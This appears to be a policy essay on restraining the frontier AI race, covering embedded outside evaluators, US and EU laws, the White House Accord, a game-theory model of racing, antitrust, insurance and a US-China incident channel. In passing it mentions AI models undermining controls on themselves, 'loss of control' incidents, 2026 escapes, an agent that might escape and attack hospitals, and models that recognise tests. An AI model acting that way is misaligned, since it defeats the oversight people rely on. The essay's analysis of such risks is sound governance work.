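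Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute. Other evaluators get less favorable terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

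OpenAI followed on 16 November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the insides of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

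OpenAI's outside assessors have less than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

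The rule about conversations matters because an engineer who thinks her managers are rushing a release is unlikely to tell an assessor if OpenAI has to be involved in the conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms and praises the choice of partners, but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention the pledge.

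The record so far is short, and Anthropic redacted much of the best evidence in METR's October assessment. Six people can't read everything. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, notes that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Suppose 5 of 1,000 training records show a serious problem, and the evaluators have time to read 60 chosen at random. They have about a 27% chance of finding at least one of the five. A small team's failure to find problems is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the team knows where to look.

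Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this could matter a great deal. Factories there normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers and the state regulator changed this for a random group of plants. A central fund paid the auditors, the researchers assigned them at random, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. Auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much came from ending the factories' choice of auditor. AI companies could copy all of these changes by paying into a common fund and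 letting somebody else assign the evaluators and recheck some of their results.

### When the law requires an audit

A company can end a voluntary pilot that becomes inconvenient, but it can't end a legal duty. Illinois's SB 315 is the closest American counterpart to the pilots because it would legally require outside audits of frontier developers. The bill is too new to have a useful record. The audits will be more valuable if the auditor doesn't depend on the developer for future work and can publish the findings.

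New York's RAISE Act relies more on disclosure. From January 2027, large developers must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $65 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in about 24 minutes, so the fine won't deter much. The reporting requirement may deter more, because hiding an incident would become a violation that officials could prove from the company's own records.

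The European Union has much stronger powers over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the same company, that would be about $2 billion. These powers could counter racing within Europe because they apply to every developer that sells there, but they give the Commission less control over a model that a company uses only in its own research.

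Four months is too short to tell whether the Commission will use its strongest powers. Companies could also weaken these laws without breaking them. The EU has already postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A regulator with too few engineers would have to rely on the companies' own explanations of their tests.

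### What the White House Accord leaves out

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Each promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord has no penalties, doesn't require companies to publish the audits, and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

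*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is mainly about the missing speed limit. It models three companies moving from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research, but the AI models already in use remain dangerous in the meantime. A catastrophe at any company wipes out the future profits of all three.

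Suppose one company is deciding whether to arrive a month later. It loses 0.25% of its expected payoff because the money comes later, and another 2.5% because a rival becomes more likely to win the commercial prize for leadership. The delay would make all three companies safer, but it counts only its own third of that benefit. It therefore accepts the delay only if the combined benefit is at least three times 2.75%, or 8.25%. In Gan's notation, the condition is

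*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *V* is the reduction in cumulative hazard from an extra month of delay by everyone, *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the right-hand side is 8.25%.

That figure is the sum of 0.25 points for impatience, 0.5 for ignoring the danger to the other companies, and 7.5 for the contest to lead. If the companies chose one pace together, only impatience would remain, because no company could get ahead by hurrying and they would count the danger to all three. They would then wait another month whenever doing so reduced the hazard by at least 0.25%.

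Gan's results and formula give these figures:

| | Months to get through the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 | 75% |
| They race, but count the danger to all three | 37 | 33% |
| They ignore the danger to the others, but speed wins no prize | 55 | 12% |
| They follow the common pace that is best for them jointly | 69 | 6% |
| They follow the best common pace with at most a year's delay | 30 | 47% |
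| They race, but spend five times as much computing power on safety | 16 | 54% |

Removing only the contest closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common pace. If the companies already counted the danger they pose to each other, removing the contest would close only the last 39%. The contest and the failure to count that danger make each other worse, so the contest's share of the gap depends on which is removed first. Gan averages the two figures and attributes 65% of the gap to the contest. That share falls to 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

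These aren't forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research, so the contest looks large partly because it has to account for a race that fast. The 69-month pace is also probably slower than any real industry would choose, because the model leaves out foreign rivals and the money companies earn from customers along the way.

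In the model, the Accord can make AI safer without slowing the race. If its audits led every company to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. The companies would also respond to the lower danger by racing harder. If they made the same safety effort but kept to a common pace, the risk would be about 4%.

One company slowing down alone does little better. If it slowed to the common pace, its rivals would slow somewhat too, but the risk would fall only to 57%.

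Gan's conclusion that the Accord won't slow the race follows almost directly from the assumption that audits change only safety effort. An audit could also persuade a board to slow down by showing that the danger is greater than the board thought. The same auditors could later check whether companies were keeping to an agreed pace. The Accord may therefore be more useful as part of a future agreement than alone.

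Surprisingly, the model also predicts that if every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the common pace. Gan calls this an ideal case. In practice, companies would publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could use whatever they released.

### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law makes it risky for companies to agree on a common pace, even if doing so would achieve much more than audits. Courts normally treat an agreement between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal, regardless of its benefits. They judge other agreements under the "rule of reason," by weighing the effects on competition.

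Antitrust authorities have good reason to distrust rivals who agree to develop something slowly. In 1969 the US government sued the large carmakers and their trade association for conspiring to delay devices to reduce air pollution. The companies had described their arrangement as cooperation on a public problem, and they settled without admitting guilt.

Good intentions may not be much of a defence under antitrust law either. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society had argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the Court held that the rule of reason does not allow a defence that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

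Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and standards work, and suggests treating limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output. But the law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that the Accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

A government can avoid much of the problem by setting the pace itself, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Congress could also pass a narrow antitrust exemption that covers only training and safety limits, requires the companies to publish the terms, and expires unless Congress renews it. Those conditions would make it harder for companies to use the talks to cut costs or divide up customers. An exemption wouldn't make anyone comply, though, so an agreement would still need evaluators with enough access to catch cheating.

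### Making developers pay for the damage

Companies hurry partly because much of the damage from an accident would fall on other people. Under liability law, courts can make the company responsible pay for some of that damage. This could also restrain an accelerationist, who may accept a risk to strangers more readily than one to his own firm.

California is now testing this in court. In November, it sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that it says showed a "loss of control", including the Hugging Face break-in, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The case hasn't established that OpenAI is liable.

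Liability works poorly when a company could cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a developer has $100 billion that a court could take, and its model has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer expects to pay only $100 million of it. It won't spend $300 million a year to remove the danger, even though doing so would prevent $1 billion a year in expected damage. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

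Insurance could close part of the gap. If the developer had to buy another $400 billion of cover, a fair premium would be about $400 million a year. If the insurer cut the premium when the risk fell, the $300 million precaution would be worth buying. The insurer could also inspect the developer or refuse to cover it.

Insurance can also make a company careless, because the insurer pays for its mistakes. Economists call this effect moral hazard, and Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers' inspections and pricing outweigh it. Supporters of regulation by insurance cite insurers that funded safety research and enforced safety codes, while critics cite insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information.

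Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers, since ordinary market pressure does least to prevent them. Trout proposes requiring frontier AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks only, through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual they own together. Without competitors, the insurer wouldn't have to lower its standards to keep clients. Developers couldn't use a pure captive, an insurer that belongs to the company it covers and so leaves the risk with that company.

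American nuclear power has a similar arrangement. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the operators contribute. Each one has a financial reason to care how safely the others run their reactors. AI developers could benefit from the same incentive, since each now gains when a rival has a setback. But the Act caps what the industry pays, so the public or the victims could bear any costs above the cap.

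It is hard to price a disaster that has never happened, and few insurers could afford to pay $400 billion for one event. No policy can compensate anyone for human extinction. Compulsory insurance is therefore most promising for large disasters that people would survive, such as a cyberattack on hospitals. Some of the precautions it would pay for, such as better containment, would also reduce the worst risks. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company didn't fund the research.

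### Washington and Beijing

American courts and insurers have little influence over a Chinese state programme. That is one reason Trump and Xi agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House promised that the dialogue would take place by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry also gave November as the date.

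The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI, so an exchange took place within the deadline. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

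The main result was an agreement that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent announced it on American television the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. China's state news agency, Xinhua, quoted Xi as saying something much vaguer, that the countries should keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing. The new understanding covers more decisions but will be harder to hold either government to.

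None of this slows the race. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American companies needed to keep their lead. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips.

The incident channel has the more modest purpose of preventing misunderstandings. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. As of September, neither government had said when the channel would open, what incidents it would cover or what information they would share, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two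 would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Congress is still arguing over national rules, so New York's 72-hour deadline could also help the channel work.

### Scored forecasts and fixed triggers

Audits and treaties are of limited use if the people who read the results explain away whatever they dislike. One remedy is to make them state in advance how likely they think an outcome is, and then score their forecasts. A common method is the Brier score, where lower is better. For a yes-or-no question, it is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event happens, a forecast of 10% scores 0.81 and a forecast of 60% scores 0.16.

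The score rewards honesty because a forecaster who believes the chance of an event is 30% will get a worse score, on average, if she gives a higher or lower number. A large enough set of her scored forecasts can therefore expose both alarmism and complacency.

When forecasts of AI's abilities have been wrong, they have so far mostly been too low. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, and superforecasters with strong records on other topics, to predict results on several AI tests. Its 2025 follow-up found that the experts had on average given the actual results a probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. The experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI reached it in July 2025. In 2026 the institute again concluded from recent test results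 that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

This should make policymakers wary of waiting until experts say dangerous abilities are close. It doesn't show that the experts also underestimated the danger, because a model can do well on a mathematics test and still behave as its developers intend. The 2025 follow-up found little sign that the people most worried about extinction had forecast AI progress better than the rest, and no one's forecast of extinction itself can be scored.

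People can also read an accurate forecast and do nothing. A fixed trigger specifies what action will follow if a measurement crosses a threshold. It is set before anyone knows the result, so a minister who has promised AI investment can't move the threshold after seeing the test result.

American banking has one of the longest-running examples of rules that require regulators to act. In the 1980s, regulators let many failing savings banks stay open, hoping they would recover, and taxpayers paid for the larger losses that followed. A 1991 law took away much of that choice. As a bank's capital falls past set levels, regulators must impose stricter limits on it, and they must usually close it within 90 days once its tangible equity drops to 2% of its assets. The law worked less well than lawmakers had hoped in the crisis that began in 2007. Many banks reached the triggers only after making the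 bad loans, and their failures were still expensive.

Triggers for AI could fail the same way if they depended on accidents or on tests that a model can recognise. Existing triggers are mostly in company safety frameworks, where the company decides whether it has reached the threshold and can rewrite the rule. A trigger would hold up better if an outside evaluator took the measurement and a law specified the response. It should also specify what evidence would justify lifting the restriction, which would limit the damage from a false alarm.

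### Asilomar

Biologists once paused their own research and later relaxed the rules as evidence came in. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. One worry was that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might infect people. Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium.

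In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace a voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk, but that nobody should do the most dangerous experiments yet. Some experiments would require sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into formal guidelines in 1976, and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

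Asilomar mainly countered racing, and it shows that competitive people can stop when the leaders of a field ask them to. But the pause was much easier than one in AI would be. It covered a few types of experiment and lasted about seven months, and biologists had plenty of other work. Many depended on the NIH for money, so the agency could withdraw grants from laboratories that ignored the guidelines. No public agency has that power over companies that raise tens of billions of dollars from investors.

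Commercial pressure was also weak. Genentech, the company that did most to start the biotechnology industry, was not founded until 1976. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists in publicly funded institutions should work out rules with the public as early as possible, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late".

AI has some of the conditions that made Asilomar work. Several leading AI researchers are asking for restraint, and developers can isolate a model, though the escapes of 2026 show that they don't yet do it reliably. But biologists could weaken a bacterium and still learn what they wanted from the experiment, whereas AI developers are trying to build more capable models.

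Even Asilomar didn't restrain a government that worked in secret. Soviet scientists attended the conference at about the time their government was setting up Biopreparat, a hidden biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering to make germs more dangerous.
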